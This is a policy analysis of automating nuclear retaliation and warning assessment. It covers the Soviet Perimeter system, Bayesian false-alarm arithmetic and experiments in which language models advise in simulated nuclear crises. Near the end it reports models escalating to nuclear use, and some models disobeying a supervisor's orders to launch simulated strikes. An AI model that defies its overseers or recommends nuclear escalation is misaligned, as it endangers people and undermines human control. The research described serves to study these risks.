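Lowther and McGiffin took the name from a Soviet system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. According to RBC's *What Is the “Dead Hand” (“Perimeter”) System and How Does It Work*, an explainer from a Russian business news outlet, a secret government decree in 1974 ordered work on a command rocket. Planners feared that an enemy would jam the normal links to the missile forces, so the rocket carried a powerful radio transmitter to broadcast the launch order as it flew. In a 1984 test, a command rocket launched from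 near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus, sent a launch order to a missile at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, and the missile hit a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel whose job was to perfect the troubled system. West Hawaii Today (2012) described it as "partially automatic". The most careful reconstruction is Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Pavel Podvig runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, and he draws on Yarynich's book, interviews and Soviet documents. In his account, the wider command system works roughly like this:

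1. The early-warning system raises an alarm. A duty officer at the General Staff connects the leaders, who probably have to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear suitcases. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connects the links they need. It does not order a launch.
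3. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. The leaders can then order a launch or decide not to.
4. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to act if the leaders cannot. The post must confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded and that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
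5. If both conditions hold, the reserve post can issue the launch order.
6. Command rockets can send the order straight to the silos, bypassing any headquarters that the attack has destroyed.

Yarynich's version, which ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* took from a *Wired* article, is similar. Officials switch the system on in a crisis. If its seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors detect a nuclear explosion, it tries to contact the leaders. If it can't reach them, authority passes to a more junior official in a protected bunker.

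Some of the disagreement is about what "Perimeter" means. Podvig uses the name for the rockets that carry the launch order, while many other writers use it for the whole system, including the sensors and the bunker. The evidence is also much better for some parts of the system than for others.

| Part of the system | How well established it is |
| --- | --- |
| Rockets relay the launch order | Well established, and nobody seriously disputes it |
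| Leaders must enable the system beforehand | Well established from Yarynich's work and Podvig's |
| A reserve post checks for explosions and for the loss of the leadership | Well established in outline, but the exact sensors and thresholds are less certain |
| The system waits between 15 minutes and an hour, then shuts down if the General Staff is still connected and the attack has stopped | Weak |
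| Three duty officers staff the bunker | Weak |
| The crew can refuse to launch | Unknown |
| The system can launch with no human decision | Disputed |

*Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground, mentions the waiting period, and Beudot's journal essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* mentions the three officers. These details could be right, but they are not reliable enough to support an argument about how much time or judgement the crew would have.

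The best evidence against a fully automatic Soviet system is a complaint from an official who wanted one. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, wrote in an internal document that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would have switched it on in a crisis and notified the adversary. Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006). Perimeter entered service the same year Belyakov complained, and he would have had little reason to do so if it were already fully automatic. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Nearly 40 years later, Lowther and McGiffin proposed much the same system, including the notice to the adversary.

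New reporting in September 2026 raised the question of whether this is still true. The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published evidence of building work at a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reported that one of Perimeter's developers now says the system can launch without the final human decision once it is in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Russian government, founded the Dossier Center, so he isn't a neutral source. The developer should know the technology, but the claim is about what the system can do, and Russia may never have used that mode. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, agrees that there was a major upgrade but sees no sign that it changed the basic principles of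 Russian command.

The evidence suggests that Perimeter kept a human in the loop during the Soviet period. Software and sensors could check the conditions by themselves, but nothing would launch unless someone in the chain of command assessed the situation and issued the order. That person was not the country's leader and may have been a junior officer with little information and strict instructions. If the developer is right about the new mode, humans would be out of the loop whenever it was active, or on the loop if the crew had time to stop the launch.

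An important difference between Perimeter and the American proposal is when each responds to an attack. A reserve post under Perimeter acts after nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet or Russian soil. In automatic mode, the American system would respond to incoming weapons detected before they landed. A cloud that looks like a missile might trigger the American system, but it cannot cause the seismic shock, radiation and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. Lowther and McGiffin's follow-up describes Perimeter as launching when it loses contact with the leaders. It omits both the explosions and the crew at the reserve post, which makes Perimeter look closer to their proposal than it was.

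### Which minutes software can save

Blair's timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles can be used to test the claim about time. If, on generous assumptions, new software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the time to connect the advisers from five minutes to three, and the time to transmit the order from two minutes to one, the president would gain five minutes.

| Stage | Minutes now | Minutes with faster software | What limits the saving |
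| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First detection | 1 | 1 | The satellite must see the hot plume |
| Assessing the warning | 3 | 1 | Staff still have to judge it |
| Notifying and connecting leaders | 5 | 3 | People have to reach a secure line |
| Briefing the president | 1 | 1 | People can only talk and listen so fast |
| Deliberating | 7 | 12 | Whatever time is left |
| Giving the order and proving identity | 1 | 1 | The president has to do it |
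| Transmitting the order | 2 | 1 | Staff must prepare and release the message |
| Checking the order and unlocking the missiles | 2 | 2 | Crews and locks exist to prevent mistakes |
| Launching from the silos | 5 | 5 | Machinery |
| Total | 27 | 27 | |

Extending the president's deliberation from seven minutes to twelve would add at most one minute with evidence from both kinds of sensor. The president would deliberate from minute 6 to minute 18, but the radars would still make contact between minutes 10 and 15, leaving three to eight minutes with both. The other four to five minutes gained would be useful for finding advisers and going over the options.

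Lowther and McGiffin's argument is stronger for a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight. The steps in Blair's timeline take 20 minutes even if the president spends no time deliberating. Faster software would cut them to 15, the whole flight time, which still leaves the president no time to decide. If an automatic system also removed the conference, the briefing and the president's order, the last silo could launch by minute 10. So in this case only software that replaces the president, rather than just helping people, can preserve the option to launch. This is the strongest part of the argument for automation, and it depends on the United States needing to launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit.

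The six-minute hypersonic missile is too fast even for the automatic system, which needs ten minutes on these assumptions. At five times the speed of sound, it would travel roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. Launched from the sea, it could reach Washington and might kill the president, but it could not reach the missile silos on the northern Great Plains.

O'Brien disputes the threat as well as the remedy. He notes that the Avangard, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it would give leaders more time, although they wouldn't know exactly where it was going. He accepts that cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but says the problem has existed for decades. Fast processing doesn't help much against these missiles. If the sensors don't detect the missile, the computers have no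 data on it to process, and an automatic system triggered by signs of an incoming weapon would not respond.

### Whether leaders would keep the extra minutes

The calculation leaves out how a rival might respond to the software. If software saved the United States five minutes but Russia moved its submarines closer to the American coast, the warning time could fall from 30 minutes to 15, a loss three times as large as the gain. Lowther and McGiffin propose a similar move by the United States, placing missiles near a rival's borders to force it to negotiate.

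Rivals may also speed up for defensive reasons. Suppose Russia learns that American missiles can leave their silos ten minutes after a suspected attack. A false alarm in the American system is now more dangerous to Russia, because there is less time to correct it. Russian commanders might then want faster warning and launch procedures of their own. Each side's faster procedures would leave the other less time to correct a mistake.

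Leaders could prevent some of this by deciding in advance how to use the time that quick analysis saves, since they might otherwise just make their decision sooner. A government could, for example, forbid any launch order until both satellites and radars had confirmed an attack, however early the first assessment arrived. There is no public evidence about whether leaders would follow such a rule in a crisis.

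### Why submarines weaken the need to hurry

Automatic launch has the clearest advantage when missiles must leave their silos before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea can fire after an attack, so automatic launch adds little for them.

Lowther and McGiffin consider waiting to retaliate. Their first alternative to the dead hand is a stronger second strike, which they accept might deter an attack. They object that the country would have to absorb many deaths and could lose its leaders and much of its command system. But a prompt launch from the silos wouldn't save those people either, because the enemy's missiles would already be on their way, though it might prevent follow-up attacks if some enemy missiles were still in their silos. Their example of a stronger second strike is to put land-based missiles on roads and railways, which would be a major change to American plans. The submarine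 force already provides much of what they want from this change.

The better objection is that submarines can't retaliate if the president is dead and nobody else can give the order. O'Brien lists several remedies, including mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring air-to-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. He also mentions letters of last resort, the sealed instructions that the British prime minister writes for each submarine commander to open if the government no longer exists. Like Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime planning sessions, a letter records a leader's wishes in advance. But the commander could have hours or days to find out what happened, and a ten-minute false alarm would never lead anyone to open the letter.

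Lowther and McGiffin treat short warning and decapitation as a single problem, but the two need different solutions. The danger of decapitation is a reason to make sure someone can order retaliation after the attack, which doesn't require a machine that can order it before the attack lands.

Soviet planners had less time than the Americans but still chose to retaliate after an attack rather than launch on warning. A government commission recommended this in the late 1960s after considering both options. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union lacked the forward radars that would have given its leaders several minutes to decide, and it expected enough missiles to survive. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Backup command posts and Perimeter were meant to ensure that the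 surviving launchers received an order. The designers also required that an unauthorised launch be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union started preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, though only after the first explosions. Russia's published doctrine now allows a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch. Podvig thinks this provision may be partly meant to make an attacker less certain, and that Russia probably still prefers to wait before retaliating.

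### States that fear decapitation

The argument is stronger for a state that could lose its leaders and its communications in one attack. Suppose a weak state's missiles would survive a first strike, but the attacker sees a 60 per cent chance of preventing anyone from ordering a launch, and so a 40 per cent chance of retaliation. An automatic system that works 95 per cent of the time when no one can order a launch raises the chance of retaliation to 97 per cent. Suppose a strong state, with many command posts and submarines at sea, has only a 2 per cent chance of being unable to order a launch. The same system raises its chance of retaliating from 98 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Both states accept similar risks of an accidental launch, but the increase in the chance of retaliation is about 30 times as large for the weak state.

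Automatic retaliation helps a weak state only if some of its missiles survive a first strike, and they may not. A state with 20 missiles at two known bases could lose all of them along with its leaders, leaving an automatic system with nothing to fire. That risk would tempt the state to launch on warning, even though it probably has fewer sensors than the United States to confirm an attack. The states that would gain most from automatic retaliation are therefore often the least able to run it safely.

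Giving launch authority to an officer in a deep bunker would solve much of the same problem. The officer might launch without good reason or be deceived by an enemy, but can also wait, look for other evidence and refuse to launch. A state might still prefer a machine if it trusted neither its officers' loyalty nor their willingness to fire.

Russia has submarines, mobile missiles and several command posts, so it is not a weak state in this sense, but it does worry about decapitation. *Russia Has Modernised the “Perimeter” Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Esina, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, quotes two foreign specialists on the work at Kosvinsky Kamen. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control researcher, thinks Russia is concerned about growing American capabilities. A lecturer at Norway's military academy links the work to the American use of bunker-busting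 bombs in Iran. Podvig rejects the idea that the upgrade shows paranoia, arguing that any nuclear state needs command posts that can survive. These interpretations are compatible, and whatever the reason for the work, a deeper bunker protects the people who give the order and so reduces the need to automate their job.

### Automated threats as a bargaining tool

Lowther and McGiffin want a dead hand to prevent an attack on the United States. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that another state could use automation to keep others from responding to its own attack. Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO intervenes. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia. The threat may become more believable if a machine will carry it out regardless.

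Political scientists compare this kind of crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain and reported the full results in January 2026 in *Delegating Destruction*. All three experiments describe a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence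 confirm that the AI system is on.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Did automation raise the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 per cent in both versions |
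| Did it reduce support for a NATO attack? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise the perceived chance of an accident? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people who read the automated version strongly opposed a NATO attack, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version, but between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported attacking. The second survey removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the difference between the versions less stark.

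The August article summarises the results by saying that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. This is true of the first survey, but the members of parliament became less willing to fight even though they did not think Russia was any more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz guess that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The members also read both versions, so some may have responded to the obvious contrast between them.

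The 39 per cent figure is evidence against the premise that automation makes retaliation look certain. In the scenario, Russia had built the system and switched it on, and Western intelligence had confirmed this, yet members still put the chance of nuclear use far below 100 per cent. A government in a real crisis would have less reliable information, and might doubt that any leader would give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz say a state could make its claim more believable with a demonstration or public and private statements. Some uncertainty might help the state, because even a small chance that the machine is on could frighten an opponent.

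The results also apply only loosely to an American dead hand. Most people already expect the United States to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its territory, so automation can add little credibility to that threat. It adds most to threats that a sensible leader would not carry out, such as the one in the Estonia scenario, which supports an invasion rather than defence.

Automating retaliation makes the threat more believable because the leader can't withdraw it, but that also makes it more dangerous. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that NATO will attack if Putin keeps control, and that the members of parliament are right to expect nuclear use in 39 per cent of such attacks. The chance of nuclear use is then about 20 per cent. If automation cuts the chance of a NATO attack by the nine points found in the survey, that chance falls to 41 per cent. But a machine that works as announced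 will fire every time NATO attacks, so the chance of nuclear use also becomes 41 per cent, about twice what it was. To keep the risk of nuclear use at 20 per cent, automation would have to cut the chance of a NATO attack by about 30 points.

Support in a survey is only a rough guide to what NATO would do, so these numbers are illustrative. They also leave out false alarms, and including them would make automation look worse. The system in the scenario responds when it detects a missile launch or aircraft, so a sensor error or a misread exercise could cause it to fire after NATO had decided to back down.

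A leader might try to get the benefit of automatic retaliation without the danger by announcing an automatic system while secretly keeping control of the launch. If the opponent believed the bluff, it would think that any false alarm on the leader's side could start a nuclear war, and might strike first. If the opponent saw through the bluff, the threat would be no more credible than an ordinary one.

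## Can AI assess an attack reliably?

How often AI would misjudge an attack depends on the task. A warning centre has to detect a launch, classify what was launched, and judge whether it is a test, an accident, a limited strike or the start of a war. Engineers have many recorded examples for detection and a fair number for classification, but almost none for judging intent.

### From a hot spot to an intention

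Detecting an intercontinental missile is the easy part of assessing an attack, because its exhaust plume is so hot. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that the plume's signal would be about 780,000 times as strong as the noise of a sensor in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, making detection almost certain. This figure was not measured and doesn't involve machine learning. It compares the plume only with noise inside the sensor, leaving out sunlit clouds.

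The same calculation sets the chance of a false detection at one in a million. At that rate, a sensor that checked a million patches of the Earth every second would produce, on average, one false detection a second. Software therefore has to follow each hot spot over several observations and decide whether it behaves like a missile, which is already a classification task.

The case for machine learning is strongest here because satellites have recorded real launches for decades. Test flights are especially useful for training because a country knows exactly what it launched in its own tests, and analysts can usually identify a rival's missile afterwards. But most tests involve only one or a few missiles, fired from familiar test sites. Wars have provided examples of larger salvos. In 2024 Iran twice fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in a single night, and recordings of such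 attacks could be used to train a model to separate overlapping plumes. However, these missiles have a shorter range than intercontinental ones, and their engines burn for less time.

Little public evidence shows how accurate the resulting models are. Northrop Grumman's figures for its false-track software do not include how many real missiles it would dismiss, and no published study appears to test a learned classifier on real missile-warning data. The nearest research concerns other problems. For example, *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts a hypersonic missile's path, and it recommends detailed simulated flights as training data. Simulation is a reasonable substitute for real data when the physics is well understood, but a rival's new missile might manoeuvre in ways the simulation's designers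 did not expect.

Physics helps much less with judging intent, because a test and an attack can begin with identical plumes. *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015) describes an early attempt to train a network to infer intent from movement. The network labelled each object on a simulated sea radar as hostile or not. It labelled every object in its test data correctly, and later flagged attacks that resembled the patterns in its training. The researchers had supplied those patterns, so the result doesn't show that the network would recognise an enemy who behaved differently.

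A model trained to recognise a large nuclear attack would have the same limitation, since nobody has ever launched one. At a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre asked, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" His opponent, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who had also worked at Anduril, argued that if computers can recognise patterns, classify objects and work out flight paths any faster than people, the military should let them. They can both be right, because recordings exist for the tasks she listed, while Scharre was talking about the war as a whole.

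The lack of examples also makes reliability hard to prove. By a common statistical rule, if a system passes a number of tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about three divided by that number. To show that software misses no more than one attack in 1,000, they would therefore need to test it on about 3,000 attacks without a miss. They have no real attacks to use, and simulated ones can't fully replace them.

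### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000 on any day, or about once in 2,700 years. A sensor catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the sensor raises an alarm, what is the chance that an attack is under way?

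The 99.9 per cent figure is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. The chance of an attack if there is an alarm is much lower, about 1 per cent. Over a hypothetical 100 million days, there would be attacks on 100 days, and the sensor would catch practically all of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real.

Suppose the system also has a second sensor of the same quality that works on different physics, as dual phenomenology requires. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (10,000 × 10,000). Now suppose that a shared fusion model processes both data streams, and that its mistakes make both sensors wrong together on 1 day in 100,000.

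| In 100 million days | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | About 100 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | About 100 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors that agree after passing through the shared model | About 100 | 1,000 | About 9% |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results:

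Odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm in an attack ÷ chance of an alarm without one)

The odds of an attack start at 1 to 1,000,000. The first alarm multiplies them by 0.999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 10,000, which brings them to 1 to 100. An independent second alarm multiplies them by about 10,000 again, to 100 to 1. With the shared model, the second sensor also gives a false alarm on one in ten of the days when the first does, so its alarm multiplies the odds by only about ten. That brings them to 1 to 10, a 9 per cent chance of attack.

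This fusion model should be compared with the two sensors kept separate, which would both give a false alarm on the same day about once in 274,000 years. The fusion model gives a false alarm about once in 274 years. A developer could describe that as a great success, because either sensor alone gives one every 27 years.

The result depends almost entirely on how often the shared model fails. If it makes both sensors wrong on 1 day in 1,000,000, the chance of an attack when they agree is about 50 per cent. If it does so on 1 day in 10,000,000, the chance is about 90 per cent. Both error rates are too low for anyone to measure by waiting for failures.

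Sensors can share errors even when every part is working as designed. Fusion software might respond to a satellite alarm by pointing the radar at the same spot and accepting a weaker echo there than it normally would. This helps the radar find a real missile sooner. But suppose the lower standard also means that the radar wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms, instead of 1 in 10,000. Both sensors would then give a false alarm together on 1 day in 1,000,000, and when they agree, the chance of an attack would be only about 50 per cent.

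Saltini and colleagues assume that AI fusion will reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. It may well do both, since software that compares two weak signals can reject a track that neither sensor could rule out alone. The military can get this benefit and keep the second sensor as a check if each data stream also goes through separate software and triggers its own alarm. The fused estimate would then supplement the two separate reports.

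### What the arithmetic leaves out

The biggest omission is that the chance of an attack changes. Suppose that in a severe crisis it rises to 1 in 1,000 a day. A single alarm from the same sensor then means about a 91 per cent chance of attack, and agreement through the shared model means about 99 per cent. Analysts already weigh the international situation, and their reading of it greatly affects the answer. If they put the daily chance at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000,000, they will take a single alarm to mean a 91 per cent chance of attack when the real chance is about 1 per cent.

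A crisis could also make the sensors less reliable, because both sides may hold exercises, jam signals and fire test missiles as warnings. If the sensor's false alarms become ten times as common while the chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

Real alarms also give officers more than a yes or no. They show how many missiles there seem to be, where they came from and whether the tracks last. An attacker might destroy or blind a sensor first, in which case the lack of an alarm would not be reassuring. The decision also depends on more than the probability of attack. A 9 per cent chance is a very good reason to wake the president and get the bombers off the ground, but a poor reason to fire missiles, because nobody can recall them.

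### Unfamiliar inputs

The false-alarm rate in the example is the same every day, but a learned model's error rate depends on its input. A nuclear war could involve hundreds of plumes at once, missiles that a rival had never tested, and explosions that dazzle infrared sensors and disturb radar. The model's performance on ordinary days would be a poor guide to its performance in such a war.

Scharre expects AI to fail badly in these conditions. He compares it with self-driving cars, which have abundant data from real roads but have still driven into parked vehicles and concrete barriers. He particularly worries about software that works well in peacetime and fails only when a crisis produces something new.

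He also said that AI can't respond flexibly to new conditions at all. That claim is too sweeping for today's general-purpose models, which can solve many problems that don't appear in their training data. It is fairer for a small program trained only on recordings of rocket plumes.

Classifiers often have no way to report that an input fits none of their categories. Suppose a model must give "missile", "space launch" and "sunlit cloud" scores that add up to 1. If a damaged detector produces a pattern unlike any of the three, the scores must still add up to 1, and "missile" may get most of the total. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that models of this kind can be confident and wrong, either reporting a missile that isn't there or failing to report one that is.

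Engineers can add an "unknown" category for inputs that differ too much from the training data. This would help, but the software might label much of a real attack "unknown", and people would then have to assess the attack themselves with less time than if they had started without the software.

### What a score of 0.97 means

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Among all the tracks that score 0.97 for "missile", 97 per cent should turn out to be missiles. A model can be good at distinguishing missiles from other objects and still give poorly calibrated scores.

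The most common reason is again that real missiles are rare. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of each class, because a model trained on very few missiles learns little about them. If a score of 0.97 is correct for such a balanced set, the odds are about 32 to 1 in favour of a missile. But at Reim's ratio of 1,200 false alarms to each real launch, the odds become 32 to 1,200, so a track that scores 0.97 has less than a 3 per cent chance of being a missile.

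Engineers can correct for this problem if they know how common missiles are in the real data. They have decades of records for ordinary launches but no known rate for nuclear attacks, so any score presented as the probability of an attack includes someone's guess about how likely one was beforehand.

Scores can also mislead when software combines them. If five tracks each have a 3 per cent chance of being false, and the software treats them as independent, it will calculate that the chance of all five being false is about 1 in 41 million. But if the same patch of sunlight or the same faulty computer produced all five, the chance is still about 3 per cent. The more false tracks a shared cause produced, the lower the software's estimate of the chance that they were all false would be.

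A model that showed the reasons for its score would be easier to check, but Saltini says engineers can build one only by giving up some performance. She is mainly describing very large models. A plume classifier could be much smaller, so the loss might be acceptable.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy, or a third party that wants to start a war, might try to hide a real attack or fake one by feeding the sensors false signals, altering data on its way to the warning centre, or corrupting the examples used to train the software. Saltini argues that AI systems have vulnerabilities that older systems don't, and that the defences against attackers exploiting them are inadequate.

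A low rate of false alarms in peacetime also doesn't measure the risk of deception. A random fault that occurs on 1 day in 10,000 will probably happen on a quiet day, when officers have good reason to doubt the warning. Someone who can cause a false alarm on purpose can wait for a crisis, when officers are most likely to believe it.

Separate sensors give some protection, because a deceiver has to fool each one and make their readings agree. Fusion software might help by detecting readings that don't match. But if both data streams pass through the same computer, the deceiver may need to break into only that computer.

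### Testing AI beside the existing system

Supporters can reply that AI might catch some of these errors by monitoring the sensors and computers for faults. In the invented example, the shared model causes 1,000 false alarms in 100 million days. If a separate monitor recognises 90 per cent of them as faults but wrongly dismisses one real attack in 100, about 100 false alarms and 99 correct alarms remain. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent.

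This is a large gain, but it adds a 1 per cent chance of dismissing a real attack. Having the monitor flag doubtful alarms to an officer would be safer than letting it cancel them by itself. The monitor would also need its own data and software, because it might repeat the fusion model's mistakes if it relied on that model's output.

A second reply is that the military could test AI without depending on it. For several years, the software would receive the same live data as the existing system, but its results would go to evaluators instead of the warning staff. The evaluators could compare the two systems on every test flight, space launch and false track, and check whether the AI's scores were calibrated. They could also replay recordings, including those from past false alarms, and add simulated attacks to the test data.

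Evaluators would learn a lot about common errors from such a trial, since the satellites produce false tracks all the time, but much less about rare ones. After five years without a false warning of attack, the true rate could still be about one every 600 days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software gives a false warning on no more than 1 day in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. To show that a shared error occurs on no more than 1 day in 100,000, they would need more than 800 years. Each time engineers retrained the model, part of the earlier record would no longer apply.

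The existing system has this problem too. Nobody has tested it in a nuclear war, and it has produced too few false alarms for anyone to estimate their rate precisely. Its advantage is that engineers can inspect its written rules and often work out which faults could affect both sensors. Saltini concludes that AI is most useful in narrow jobs where another system can take over if it fails. Detecting and classifying launches could be such a job, but using a single model to judge the whole attack would not be.

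### Language models as crisis advisers

Judging a rival's intent requires knowledge of its politics and military habits, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, contain a lot of that knowledge. They usually take in text and return text, such as a summary of intelligence or a list of options, while other models process sensor data. Experiments with language models in simulated crises therefore provide evidence about AI advice, not about how well software can tell a missile from a cloud.

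*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each simulation, the same language model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days and chose each nation's actions from a list of 27. The actions ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described their consequences. The researchers ran five models ten times each in three scenarios, which began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, for a total of 150 simulations.

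GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of their actions. Because the nations took hundreds of actions in each simulation, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation in the peaceful scenario. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and it gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one of them.

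Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that had similar findings for 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1. Some of those models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the risk.

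In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

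At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models reached full strategic war three times, once because Gemini deliberately chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

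GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, testing the model only in games without a deadline would have given a badly misleading picture of its behaviour.

The game's rules probably contributed to the aggression. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two choices. A side that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory, and a large enough loss ended the game. Real leaders can sometimes trade concessions to end a crisis, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba.

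*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) describes a much simpler test. A model advises a country called Alpha on the last move of a game against Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. Launching guarantees victory, and Beta cannot retaliate. Touchent tried nine models in three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. He presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

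When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero and Gemini Pro 3.1's fell to 13 per cent, from 53 per cent in English. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language.

These rates are weak evidence of how the models would advise in a real crisis, because the instructions told them to win and made launching the winning move. The differences between conditions are more useful, because the military facts were identical in each. Telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate in that situation from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

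The largest experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also appeared in August. It posed 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision tools, collaborated on the project. The decision-makers in the scenarios were real countries, and 76 of the scenarios concerned escalation. In those, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

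Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. That combined share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that the difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

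They also asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second try might produce a nuclear threat instead of a diplomatic response. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, and reducing it would probably make the answers more consistent. That wouldn't necessarily make them better, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

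| Experiment | What the models did | Size | Nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight invented nations for 14 days | 5 models, 150 simulations | 0 to 0.21% of actions for four models, about 7% for the one without safety training |
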